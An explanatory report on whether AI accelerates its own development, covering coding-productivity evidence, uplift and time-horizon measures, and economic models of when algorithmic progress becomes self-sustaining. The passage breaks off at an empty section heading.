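# Measuring whether AI speeds up its own development: the evidence from software productivity

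## From coding tools to a possible feedback loop

AI systems are software, and they now write much of the software at the companies that build them. In *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic, which makes Claude, report that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's shared codebase as of May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. If better models (the trained programs at the core of AI systems) speed up the work of building models, and faster work produces better models sooner, each improvement could speed up the next.

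Most of the evidence on whether AI already speeds up its own development comes from studies of programmers' productivity. These studies measure how much more a programmer gets done with an AI tool than without one, which is a narrower question.

### How software gets made

Software development starts with a specification of what a program should do, such as let customers export their invoices as a spreadsheet. A programmer then writes the code and saves it in small batches, called commits, to a repository, the shared store that holds a project's code and its history. When the change looks ready, the programmer opens a pull request, a proposal to merge it into the shared code. Colleagues review the proposal and may ask for fixes, while automatic tests check that the new feature works and that the old ones still do. After the merge, users get the change when a new version is released. These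 steps often overlap, and a failed test or a user's complaint can send the work back to an earlier one.

Programmers first used AI tools to help write code. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) dates the first generation from 2019 to 2023. Products such as Deep TabNine and GitHub Copilot suggested the next lines, or a whole function, as the programmer typed. Chat assistants followed, beginning with ChatGPT in November 2022. They could explain an error or write a snippet, but the programmer still had to copy the code into the project and run it.

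In 2023 developers also released programs such as AutoGPT, which could write files and try again after a failure. Models at the time were too weak to do this for long. On SWE-bench, a test in which a model receives a real codebase and bug report and must fix the bug, the best model solved 1.96% of the tasks. Models have since nearly saturated the test.

Coding agents now do what AutoGPT attempted. A coding agent is an AI system that writes, runs and revises code over many steps with little human input. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) describes how an agent, given a goal, reads the existing code, plans a change, edits the files, runs the tests and uses the error messages to try again. Agents also open their own pull requests and respond to reviewers' comments. At Anthropic, they can work for hours and pass parts of a job to other agents. An automated Claude reviewer there reads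 every proposed change before it is merged.

AI has spread from writing code into testing and some of the reviewing. It has made less progress with specification, where Anthropic still sees large gaps in Claude's judgement about which goals to pursue. People also still do a lot of checking. *Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects* (Raida, 2026) reports that in mid-2025 a single person usually oversaw an agent's pull request in open-source projects (projects whose code anyone can read and propose changes to).

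### What researchers count

Each step leaves traces, and a study of productivity has to pick one.

| Measure | What it counts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Task time | Hours from start to finish on a given task | Whether the task was worth doing |
| Lines of code | Lines added to the shared code | Quality, and padding |
| Commits | Saved batches of changes | Their size, since some people save hourly and others weekly |
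| Pull requests | Proposed or merged changes | Their size and difficulty, and the effort of reviewing them |
| Releases | New versions that reach users | How much changed in each, and all work that never ships, such as experiments |
| Value | What the work is worth to the team or its users | Little in principle, but no log records it and people have to estimate it |

The measures of coding output that are easiest to collect are also the easiest to inflate. AI-written code can be longer than human code for the same job. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI-evaluation non-profit METR, notes that developers in one of its trials added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. Commit counts have the same weakness on a larger scale. GitHub, which hosts most of the world's repositories, recorded about one billion commits in 2025 and by mid-2026 was on pace for 14 billion that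 year. This increase does not show that the amount of useful software being produced also grew fourteenfold.

Task time has a different problem, because measuring it fairly requires some people to do some tasks without AI, and many no longer want to. METR (2026) reported in February that 30% to 50% of the developers in its study were not submitting some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. Those are probably the tasks where AI helps most, so the study would understate the gain.

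### The links of the loop

AI can speed up its own progress only if better models make coding faster, faster coding speeds up AI research, faster research yields better algorithms, and those algorithms improve the next model. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) call this the core feedback loop and define its strength as how much a given rise in one generation's capabilities raises the capabilities of the next.

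The step from a better model to faster coding is by far the best-studied part of the loop. A model that can finish longer jobs without help saves its user more time, provided the user has suitable jobs to give it and does not spend the saved time checking the results.

Speeding up AI research is harder than speeding up coding. Anthropic divides the work of building a model into engineering (writing code, running the infrastructure and overseeing the training) and research (choosing experiments, interpreting the results and deciding what to try next). If only the coding gets faster, the remaining work limits how much the whole process can speed up, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law. This has already happened at Anthropic, where agents now produce code faster than people can review it.

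Computing power may also be the slow part. AI experiments often involve training a model, so a team that can write the code for ten times as many experiments may still have to wait for the chips to run them. For this reason Tom Davidson, who has modelled such loops for several years, separates two questions in *Updates from METR report* (2026): how much research labour a better model adds, and how much that labour adds to total research effort if the supply of computing power does not grow any faster.

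Faster research contributes to the loop only if it produces better algorithms, meaning better methods of training and running models. Progress in algorithms is usually measured by algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computing power needed to train a model to a given level of capability. For example, according to Cunningham and colleagues, the computing power needed to train a model to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, at predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. More research effort may not keep producing gains of that size, because researchers tend to find the easy improvements first.

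Finally, the better algorithms have to produce a better model, which also requires training data and computing power. Some improvements help mainly in very large training runs, so a company whose stock of chips stopped growing might gain less from them than past experience suggests.

A typical productivity study measures only the faster coding, usually at companies or open-source projects that do not build AI. Suppose a bank's programmers finish their tasks in half the time. That is informative about coding agents, but the bank trains no models, so the gain goes into banking software rather than further AI development. Even inside an AI company, a figure for how much faster people work with AI does not show how much *additional* help each improvement in the model brings, which is what the strength of the feedback loop depends on.

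METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is one notable exception to this narrow view. Outside evaluators examined AI development inside the company. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), they found it was running about twice as fast as a year earlier.

### Help, automation and acceleration

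People often use "recursive self-improvement" to mean three different things. The weakest meaning is that AI helps with its own development. This is already true but not very remarkable, since most technologies do something similar. For example, engineers have long used computers to design the next computers.

A much stronger claim is that AI development is fully automated, so that an AI system designs and builds its successor without people. Anthropic uses the phrase in this sense and says that it has not reached that point. Cunningham and colleagues add that AI might become able to do all the research as well and as cheaply as people do, while companies keep employing researchers because of regulation or slowness to change.

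The third is self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps speeding up even if outside inputs such as staff and computing power stop growing. Full automation does not guarantee it. Davidson expects that automating AI research would make progress two to three times faster even if no acceleration followed, in which case the pace would jump once and then stop rising. Self-sustaining acceleration could also, in theory, happen with some people still at work, because it depends on whether each improvement makes the next one come sooner.

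The idea of a runaway feedback loop goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent" machine could design still better machines and that there would then "unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". Cunningham and colleagues disagree with "unquestionably" because the explosion may not happen if ideas become harder to find or some necessary input runs short.

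### Uplift, speedup and two capability scales

Uplift is the factor by which AI raises a person's output. An uplift of 2 means twice the output the person would produce without AI, but the number depends heavily on how one defines output. METR (2026) shows this with a small example in a note from May.

An engineer works eight hours a day, split evenly between writing documents and writing pull requests. Each document or pull request takes an hour, so the engineer finishes four of each per day. Then an AI tool halves the time a pull request takes but doesn't speed up documents. The engineer keeps the even split and now finishes four documents and eight pull requests a day.

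Speed uplift is how much longer the tasks done with AI would have taken without it. The new day's work would have taken twelve hours instead of eight, a speed uplift of 1.5. Value uplift is how much more valuable the person's total work has become. Calculating it requires an assumption about what the work is worth. If value is the square root of documents times pull requests, it goes from 4 to about 5.7, a value uplift of 1.41.

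The two figures are close here because the tool saves only a modest amount of time. If AI instead cut a pull request from five hours to one, the same formula for value would give a speed uplift of 3 but a value uplift of only 2.24. The gap is larger because people shift towards work that now takes less time. In a survey report, also from May, METR (2026) describes a researcher who has AI build an interactive dashboard for some data. Speed uplift is large because building the dashboard by hand would have taken far longer, but the project hardly needed one.

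R&D speedup is the factor by which AI raises the overall pace of AI R&D (the research and engineering that produces new AI systems), with computing power counted as an input. It will normally be smaller than the uplift of the people involved, because labour is only one of the inputs. Kwa works through a case in which an AI company's staff produce eight times as much code, though not all of Kwa's colleagues accept the modelling. If coding used to fill half their time, and the extra code is as good as the old, a standard economic formula gives each researcher an uplift of √8, or 2.83. If labour counts for 55% and computing power for 45%, the R&D speedup is 2.83 to the power 0.55, or 1.77. With those weights, doubling the pace of R&D would take an uplift of about 3.5.

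The remaining two measures describe the models themselves. A model's time horizon is how long a task takes a skilled human when the model has a 50% chance of completing it. To estimate this, METR pays professionals to do a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and times them. It then runs the model on the same tasks, fits a curve relating the model's success rate to task length, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

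GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025, had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. More recent models have much longer time horizons. According to Anthropic, METR put Claude Mythos Preview, a model from 2026, at 16 hours or more, which was about the most METR could measure without new tasks. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities that matter for AI R&D were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

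A time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take a person, not how long a model can work unattended. The model usually finishes such tasks several times faster than the person did. The people METR times are also new to the code, so someone who knows a project well would need less time. A longer horizon does not translate directly into faster research. As METR (2026) explained in January, one would also have to know how long people spend writing instructions, waiting for the model and checking its work.

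The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, combines a model's results on many benchmarks (standard tests) into a single score. As of mid-2026, it used 41 benchmarks. Epoch AI works out how hard each benchmark is from the results of models that have taken several, then gives models more credit for doing well on the hard ones. A combined score is useful because models keep reaching the top of individual tests, which can then no longer tell them apart.

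Only the differences between models' scores are meaningful, because Epoch AI set the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of five points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon. Claude Opus 4.7 and its successor, Opus 4.8, are one point apart.

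## The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

Whether AI progress would keep speeding up by itself depends on two opposing forces. Better AI adds to research effort, but good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Economists have studied the second force for decades. Cunningham and colleagues add AI piece by piece to one of the economists' standard models.

### Ideas that get harder to find

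In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed a model in which the rate of new discoveries depends on how much research people do and on how much they have already discovered. Applied to AI, the discoveries are better algorithms, and algorithmic efficiency (A) measures what they add up to. The usual form of the model is:

improvement in A per year = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

L is the amount of research labour and δ is a constant for how productive each researcher is. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) explains the two exponents. λ reflects "stepping on toes", meaning that twice as many researchers get less than twice as much done because they duplicate each other's work and have to coordinate. If λ is 0.5, doubling the researchers raises the yearly improvement by only 41%. β reflects "fishing out", the tendency of later ideas to be harder to find.

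Fishing out can slow the growth rate of A even when the yearly improvement gets larger in absolute terms. Suppose β is 0.5 and A doubles from 100 to 200 while the research staff stays the same. If the yearly improvement was 10 points when A was 100, it is about 14 points when A is 200. Growth has therefore fallen from 10% a year to about 7%.

An elasticity measures the size of such an effect as the percentage change in an output caused by a 1% change in one input while the other inputs stay fixed. In this example, a 1% rise in A raises the yearly improvement by about 0.5%, so the elasticity is 0.5. The elasticities in Jones's equation are the exponents.

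If the elasticity of A's yearly improvement with respect to A is below one, the growth rate falls toward zero as A rises, unless the research workforce keeps growing. At exactly one, A grows exponentially, by the same percentage every year. Above one, the growth rate rises with A even without extra researchers, so the acceleration is self-sustaining.

In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, the elasticity has been well below one, and steady improvement has required ever more research effort. Jones thought the same was true of technology as a whole, with a growing population supplying the extra researchers. But human populations grow slowly, whereas a company can run more copies of an AI model as soon as it has the chips.

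Jones's model is one of several theories of growth. *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation* argues that the effective altruism community, which hosts much of the discussion of these loops, may have relied on it too much. In one alternative, entrepreneurs who find a product too hard to improve replace it with a new one that has more room for improvement. That would make the difficulty of improving any one product weaker evidence that innovation as a whole is getting harder.

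### AI as a research input

Cunningham and colleagues add two links to Jones's model. Algorithmic efficiency and the computing power used for training together determine how capable AI models are, and those models help people find further algorithmic improvements.

A rise in A now affects the yearly improvement both directly, as in Jones's model, and by making AI more capable. The strength of the effect through AI is the product of the elasticities at each step. For example, if 1% more algorithmic efficiency makes models 2% more capable, and 1% more capability raises the yearly improvement by 0.15%, the strength is 2 × 0.15, or 0.3. Progress accelerates by itself if the strengths of the direct effect and the effect through AI add up to more than one.

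With a direct effect of 0.5, as in the example above, a path of 0.3 through AI gives a total of 0.8. Progress is faster than it would be without AI's help, but it still slows over time. It accelerates only if the path through AI contributes more than 0.5, which is the shortfall left by fishing out.

### A version that companies could measure

The effect of a more capable model on the rate of discovery is hard to observe directly, so Cunningham and colleagues combine human researchers, the computing power that runs AI researchers and the computing power for experiments into one quantity, research effort. They assume that AI capability speeds up discovery only by adding to this effort.

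The condition then involves four elasticities:

- a: how much the yearly improvement responds to existing algorithmic efficiency
- b: how much the yearly improvement responds to research effort
- c: how much research effort responds to AI capability
- d: how much AI capability responds to algorithmic efficiency

Acceleration requires a + b × c × d > 1. Subtracting a from both sides gives b × c × d > 1 − a. As long as a is below one, dividing by 1 − a then gives:

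b/(1 − a) × c × d > 1

For acceleration to sustain itself, the product of three terms must exceed one: the returns to research, b/(1 − a); the elasticity of research effort to capability; and the elasticity of capability to algorithmic efficiency.

This form lets us estimate the returns to research from two growth rates. Growth in research effort raises the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, in proportion to b times the growth rate of effort. Fishing out lowers it, in proportion to (1 − a) times the growth rate of efficiency. If efficiency grows at a steady rate, the two effects cancel out, so dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of effort gives b/(1 − a). For example, if efficiency grows by 5% a year while effort grows by 10%, the returns to research are about 0.5. This method works only while the growth rate of efficiency is roughly steady, and a strong feedback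 loop would change that rate.

The returns to research also determine how much AI must help for progress to accelerate. With returns of 0.5, a company needs 2% more research effort for every 1% gain in efficiency to maintain its pace. The other two terms measure how much extra effort that 1% gain supplies through better AI, and the pace rises if it supplies more than 2%.

The response of research effort to capability is the harder of these two terms to measure, because it requires knowing how much more research gets done when models improve slightly. The response of capability to algorithms depends on the scale used for capability, which is partly arbitrary. The choice of scale doesn't affect the condition, because a scale that doubles the response of capability to algorithms also halves the response of research effort to capability.

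The condition becomes simpler if AI does all the research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) considers a company whose algorithmic progress lets its models run on less compute. Each time efficiency doubles, the company can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. The last two terms then multiply to one, so progress accelerates only if the returns to research are above one. With returns of 0.8, even a fully automated company's progress would gradually slow after a huge one-off increase in research effort.

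Progress might instead make the models smarter. Chan and colleagues get the same result for that case if they assume that doubling training efficiency is worth as much as doubling the number of researchers, an assumption they call "potentially questionable". Even a very large number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius. If so, smarter models would add more to research effort than the assumption implies.

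### One company on each side of the threshold

Two hypothetical companies keep their human staff and stock of chips fixed, and differ only in how much research effort they gain when their models improve.

| | Company X | Company Y |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to research | 1 | 1 |
| Extra research effort from 1% more capability | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Extra capability from 1% more algorithmic efficiency | 2% | 2% |
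| Product of the three terms | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| Months for each successive doubling of algorithmic efficiency | 12, 13.8, 15.8, 18.2 | 12, 10.4, 9.1, 7.9 |

At Company X, a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency makes the models 2% more capable, which adds 0.6% to research effort. The company needs 1% more research effort to keep up its pace, so each doubling of efficiency takes longer than the last. At Company Y, the same gain adds 1.4% to research effort, so each doubling takes less time than the last. The number of months each doubling takes also depends on a and b separately, and the table uses 0.5 for both.

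If nothing at Company Y ever changed, the doublings would become so short that infinitely many would fit into less than eight years. Ord doubts that anyone working on these models expects this to happen. One reason is the time it takes to go once around the loop, which Ord calls the generation time. A company has to design an improvement, train a model with it and put the model to work before that model can help with the next improvement. If this always takes at least a week, for example, there can be at most 52 rounds in a year, and a finite number of finite improvements cannot add up to infinity.

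Even with such a limit, growth can be faster than exponential if each round brings a bigger percentage gain than the last. Ord finds it quite plausible that each round will instead bring roughly the same percentage gain, while AI makes the rounds shorter. Progress would then speed up until the rounds could get no shorter, continue for a while at a fast but steady rate, and level off as AI approached some ceiling. Training a frontier model can currently take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues, though companies can also improve an existing model without training a new one from scratch.

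### How the condition can hold and then lapse

All the elasticities can change as AI improves, so a company could meet the condition one year and fail it the next. Chan and colleagues point out that the returns to research must eventually fall below one, because AI progress will run into computational and physical limits. Acceleration could stop long before AI reaches those limits.

A shortage of one input slows research most when other inputs cannot replace it. Suppose AI can write code and run experiments, but people still have to judge which experiments are worth running, a skill AI researchers often call taste. Once staff spend almost all their time judging, further improvements in coding add very little research, as Amdahl's law implies. The response of research effort to capability, one of the three terms in the condition, has then fallen towards zero.

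A shortage of computing power can have the same effect, whether there are too few chips to run the AI researchers or too few for their experiments. It is unclear how serious the second shortage would be. Chan and colleagues write that if testing an idea properly requires experiments that grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data available suggest that better software alone could not cause an intelligence explosion. More efficient algorithms wouldn't solve this by themselves, because they reduce the computing power needed for experiments and for the largest training runs by the same proportion. But researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small experiments, and AI might help them get better at it.

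Other shortages weaken the link between algorithms and capability. Chan and colleagues expect that after 2028 new internet data will arrive too slowly to sustain today's pace of progress. In mathematics and coding, developers have partly got around this by having models try problems and learn from whether their answers were right. This is harder in biology, where checking an answer may take a slow and costly experiment.

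For algorithms that help only in large training runs, Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme case in which capability equals training compute (the computing power used for training) multiplied by the smaller of algorithmic efficiency and training compute. If training compute is 10, raising efficiency from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it further to 1,000 adds nothing until the company gets more chips.

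But the history of AI may make this problem look worse than it is. Companies have been adding chips rapidly, so they have had good reason to look for algorithms that work well in large training runs. If they could no longer add chips, they might look for and find algorithms that make better use of small runs.

An algorithm can also be close to the best possible. For example, if a kernel (a small program that carries out a model's calculations on a chip) already runs at 50% of the maximum possible efficiency, AI can at most double its efficiency. Other algorithms have improved by factors of hundreds or more, and nobody knows how much more they can improve.

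Acceleration can stall even when there's plenty of room for improvement, if AI can only improve part of the process. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt. Suppose training a model takes two steps, both necessary, and the computing costs of the steps add up. If A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two steps, the overall efficiency A follows from:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

Let the second step use 90% of the computing power at the start, and suppose AI can improve only that step.

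| Improvement in the second step | 1/A₁ + 1/A₂ | Overall efficiency (A) | Gain in A from a further 1% improvement in the second step |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.1 + 0.9 = 1 | 1 | 0.9% |
| 10 times | 0.1 + 0.09 = 0.19 | 5.3 | 0.47% |
| 100 times | 0.1 + 0.009 = 0.109 | 9.2 | 0.08% |
| 1,000 times | 0.1 + 0.0009 = 0.1009 | 9.9 | 0.01% |

The first tenfold improvement in the second step makes the whole process more than five times as efficient. The next less than doubles its efficiency, and the third adds only 8%. However good the second step becomes, overall efficiency can never rise above 10 times its starting level, because the first step hasn't improved. Progress could accelerate at first, and the loop would meet the condition for a while. For the acceleration to continue, AI would have to start improving the first step too.

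Cunningham and colleagues consider growth spurts likely because AI will probably help much more with some parts of model development than with others. They expect it to help most with work whose results are easy to check, such as making a finished model cheaper to run. Designing a new architecture (the basic structure of a model) is harder to automate because testing a design can take a lot of computing power.

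### Narrow and broad capabilities

The feedback loop requires only that AI be good at improving AI. Cunningham and colleagues therefore separate narrow capabilities, which help to find better algorithms, from broad capabilities, which raise economic output. The condition for algorithmic efficiency to accelerate depends only on the narrow capabilities. In principle, AI could get better and better at optimising training code while its ability to run a business or treat patients improved at an ordinary pace.

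This could happen if larger models become better than people at optimising algorithms but lack the data to become as good at other practical work. Computers already outperform people at many well-defined optimisation problems.

Broad capabilities will accelerate too only if they keep benefiting enough from better algorithms. At Company Y, each 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency raises the growth rate of efficiency by 0.2%. If the same gain reduces the effect of algorithms on broad capabilities by 0.3%, the growth of broad capabilities slows even as algorithmic progress speeds up. A small effect of AI on the wider economy is therefore weak evidence against a feedback loop inside AI companies. For the same reason, rapid gains on coding tests would not show that AI was improving as quickly at other tasks.

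The line between narrow and broad acceleration is less clear in practice. Acceleration in tasks that are easy to check would probably also reach mathematics and much of ordinary programming. Cunningham and colleagues add that a system built for narrow optimisation might discover, say, how to make models learn from far fewer examples, which could also quickly improve broad capabilities.

### The slower loop through revenue and investment

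The argument so far assumes a fixed amount of computing power, but AI companies use their income to buy more. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models this economic loop alongside the technological one. In the model, research in one sector makes research in other sectors more productive, as when better chips help people develop better software. AI also raises economic output, and some of that output pays for more research and more chips. Growth becomes explosive, meaning faster than exponential, if these loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

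Davidson, Halperin and colleagues give a non-technical account of the same model in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*. They say that for acceleration to sustain itself, each dollar spent on running AI must eventually produce more than a dollar of output. Whether it does depends on how much of the economy's income goes to workers, how quickly returns diminish in each area of technology, and what share of tasks AI has taken over.

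If AI automated the same share of tasks in every sector, automating 13% would be enough for explosive growth, and automating 8% would double the economy's long-run growth rate. Research on computer hardware matters especially, because its returns have diminished much more slowly than those of other research. Automating a task there contributes about ten times as much to explosive growth as automating a task in the production of ordinary goods and services. In one simple simulation, automating all of software research and 5% of tasks in other sectors sends output towards infinity within six years.

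These percentages are low partly because of how the model combines the work of people and AI. It assumes that growth in the automated tasks keeps raising output at the same rate, however far the remaining human tasks fall behind. If the human tasks instead limit total output, each additional AI worker adds less than the last, and growth trails off. Davidson and colleagues think such bottlenecks are important, but they show that growth can still become explosive if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough. Whether it will do so is an open empirical question. Even with explosive growth, an economy just above the threshold could take many decades to change dramatically.

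The 13% threshold applies to a whole economy that keeps buying more chips, whereas the three-term condition is for AI progress to accelerate with a fixed number of chips. Part of the economic loop doesn't require AI to do any research. A company can sell a better model, spend the revenue on more training compute and use that to train a still better model. Rising investment could therefore speed up AI progress even if AI couldn't help improve algorithms.

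The economic loop is slower because building chip factories and data centres takes years, while a company can use a better model in its own research almost at once. However, AI companies pay for much of their spending with outside investment, so investors' expectations can drive the loop for some time before the revenue arrives.

### Why a large uplift doesn't settle the matter

A company can have a large uplift and still be well below the threshold, because meeting it depends on how much research effort *rises* with each further gain in capability.

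Suppose AI has quadrupled research effort at one company, but this took eight doublings of the models' capability. On average, each doubling raised research effort by 19%, which is an elasticity of 0.25. At a second company, AI has raised research effort by only 50%, but all of that came from the most recent doubling, which is an elasticity of about 0.58. If the other two terms are 1 and 2, as they were for Companies X and Y, the products are 0.5 and about 1.17. The second company is above the threshold, even though AI has raised its research effort by much less.

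The average for the first company could hide a recent change. If the last of its eight doublings contributed most of the gain, the company might now be above the threshold too. Cunningham and colleagues think the elasticity has been rising, since going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Finding a company's current elasticity would therefore require measuring research effort with several successive models and how much more capable each model was than the last.

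## What a loop would look like in measured rates

Suppose an AI company's algorithmic efficiency has been doubling every 12 months, and a year later it is on pace to double in just over ten months. Self-sustaining acceleration would produce that change, but so would at least three other things. The staff may have adopted a new tool that gave them a one-time boost. The company may have started adding people and chips faster. Or progress may look faster only because of what people count or the scale they use. These causes would lead to different growth rates in later years, so a longer record can often distinguish them.

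### A tool that gives a one-time boost

Cunningham and colleagues derive an equation for how the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency itself changes. In the letters of the previous section, where a is the response of the yearly improvement to existing efficiency and b its response to research effort, the equation is:

yearly change in efficiency's growth rate = b × growth rate of research effort − (1 − a) × growth rate of efficiency

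The change on the left is proportional, so 0.1 means the growth rate itself rises by about 10% a year. The last term is the drag from fishing out, which gets stronger the faster efficiency grows.

In a hypothetical company where a and b are both 0.5, and research effort and efficiency both double every year, the two terms cancel and the pace is steady. If a coding agent then doubles the staff's research effort overnight but never gets any better, efficiency immediately grows 1.41 times as fast (2 to the power 0.5), a pace at which it would double in 8.5 months. But the brake is now stronger and research effort is back to doubling once a year, so the growth rate drifts down towards its old value.

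The table compares this company with Company Y from the previous section, whose loop is above the threshold and whose human staff and chips stay fixed. Each entry is the number of months efficiency would take to double at its growth rate at that time.

| Years since the start | Effort doubles overnight, once | The same boost, spread over two years | Loop above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.5 | 12 | 12 |
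| 1 | 9.5 | 10.4 | 10.3 |
| 2 | 10.2 | 9.4 | 8.7 |
| 3 | 10.8 | 10.2 | 7.0 |
| 4 | 11.1 | 10.7 | 5.3 |
| 5 | 11.4 | 11.1 | 3.7 |

The middle case is the most realistic version of a one-time boost, since people take time to adopt a tool. After a year it is almost impossible to distinguish from the loop. Even after two years, someone looking only at that company's record (12, 10.4, 9.4) might well predict an explosion. The difference becomes obvious in the third year, when the tool has finished spreading and the pace starts to fall back.

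The boost puts the company about a year ahead of where it would otherwise have been. The company keeps that lead but not the higher growth rate.

Coding agents keep improving, so a company may get one boost after another. These boosts form a feedback loop only if each boost helps bring out the next model sooner, and even then the feedback may be too weak to sustain acceleration. If a supplier would have released its better model on the same date anyway, the company has had several one-time boosts.

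### More people and more chips

Inputs that grow at a steady rate don't make progress accelerate. In the example, research effort doubles every year and so does efficiency. If the company starts tripling its effort every year, efficiency will eventually triple every year too. Its doubling time falls from 12 months to about 7.6 months over several years and then stays there. During those years the curve bends upwards just as it would with a loop.

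More training compute also makes models more capable, even if nobody has improved an algorithm. Researchers therefore usually calculate algorithmic efficiency as a remainder, which is the part of the gain in capability that growth in training compute doesn't explain. Economists calculate productivity growth in a similar way, and in both cases any mistake in the rest of the calculation ends up in the remainder.

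The mistake can be large. In the earlier extreme case, capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of efficiency and training compute. If efficiency stays at 1,000 while training compute rises from 10 to 20, capability rises from 100 to 400. Dividing capability by training compute gives a measured efficiency of 10 before and 20 after, so efficiency appears to double without any new algorithms.

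Real algorithms are less extreme, but the gains from some still depend on scale. Chan and colleagues mention the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, which brings large gains in big training runs but fairly small ones in small runs. They expect this to make past estimates of the returns to research too high for a company whose computing power has stopped growing.

### A different count or a different scale

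Anyone who tracks discoveries has to decide what counts as one. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by an internal model. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) notes that these fell into 372 families of related results. Both counts are correct, but a chart that switched from families to manuscripts would show output nearly doubling even if the work itself had not changed. Pull request counts rise in the same way when agents split their work into smaller pull requests.

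Even with a fixed count, whether progress appears to accelerate can depend on the scale. Ord gives the example of chess programs, which have improved roughly linearly on Elo, the standard rating system for players. Elo is logarithmic, and every 400 points multiply the odds of winning by ten. The same programs have improved exponentially when measured by those odds.

Reliability is a more worrying case because it matters for coding agents. Suppose an agent's success rate rises by 2.5 percentage points a year, from 90% to 92.5%, 95% and 97.5%. The average number of tasks per failure then rises from 10 to about 13, 20 and 40, and at 100% it would be infinite. Ord thinks METR's time horizon behaves somewhat like the number of tasks per failure. It could in principle become infinite once a model was perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the test, even if the model still lacked skills that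 the test doesn't cover, such as learning from few examples.

### A loop too weak to notice

The loop at Company Y is strong enough to stand out within a few years. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, shows that a loop can be above the threshold and still be very hard to see. The model has four main quantities:

- Recursive gain: how much a small rise in AI's research capability could raise the productivity of later AI research, if nothing got in the way
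- Surviving share: the fraction of that gain that makes it through testing, review, training and deployment into the next system
- Hardening: how much the same small rise in capability *lowers* research productivity, because the easier ideas have gone
- Delay: how long an improvement takes to come back as more productive research

Burtsev's recursive reproduction number, R, is the recursive gain multiplied by the surviving share and divided by the hardening. Suppose one more point of capability could make research 3% more productive, 60% of that gain survives, and harder ideas take away 1.5%. The surviving gain is 1.8%, so R is 1.8/1.5, or 1.2. R plays the same role as the product of the three terms in the previous section, which was 0.6 for Company X and 1.4 for Company Y.

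The surviving share is different from the degree of automation. It can be high in a process with many people if they check and adopt AI's work efficiently, and it can be low in a highly autonomous process if most of the results fail testing.

R works a little like the reproduction number of an epidemic, which is the number of people each infected person goes on to infect. Imagine that a lucky discovery puts a company slightly ahead of the path it was on. If R is below one, the lead fades over the following development cycles. If R is above one, the lead grows, and when R is only slightly above one it grows at a yearly rate of about:

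vσ(R − 1) / (1 + vσRτ)

Here v is the speed at which capability is rising, σ is the hardening and τ is the delay in years. If vσ is 1 per year, harder ideas alone would cut research productivity by almost two-thirds over a year at the current pace. With an R of 1.2 and a delay of half a year, the formula gives:

1 × 0.2 / (1 + 1 × 1.2 × 0.5) = 0.2 / 1.6 = 0.125

The lead therefore grows by about 12.5% a year and takes about five and a half years to double. Ordinary noise in benchmark scores could easily hide growth this slow.

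More staff or more chips raise v but don't change R, because they speed up the exhaustion of easy ideas as much as they speed up the feedback. The lead's growth rate does rise, but only up to a limit set by the delay. For an R of 1.2 and a delay of half a year, the limit is ln(1.2)/0.5, or about 36% a year, however much the company spends.

Burtsev concludes that rapid growth in capability is "neither necessary nor sufficient" evidence of a self-amplifying loop. A loop that has just crossed the threshold may look like ordinary progress, while money, staff, and feedback that never reaches the threshold can produce fast progress with R below one.

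Some simulations in the paper show how much feedback below the threshold can matter. Without feedback, simulated AI takes 24 years to reach a marker for artificial general intelligence (broad competence across a chosen set of tasks) and 96 years to reach one for superintelligence. With weak feedback that keeps R below one throughout, it takes about 21 and 74 years. With stronger feedback that pushes R modestly above one for a while, it takes about 13 and 25 years, although R drops back below one well before the first marker. Burtsev chose the feedback strengths to illustrate different patterns, so the dates aren't forecasts, but the simulations show that the amplification can end before its largest effects arrive.

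Measuring a single company could also miss a loop that runs through several. Suppose each gain at one of two similar companies leads to a further gain 0.7 times as large at the same company and 0.4 times as large at the other, which benefits through published papers, shared tools and people changing jobs. Each company alone is below the threshold of 1, but the two together have a reproduction number of 1.1, because a one-unit gain at both leads to a further gain of 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1 units at each.

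### How long detection would take

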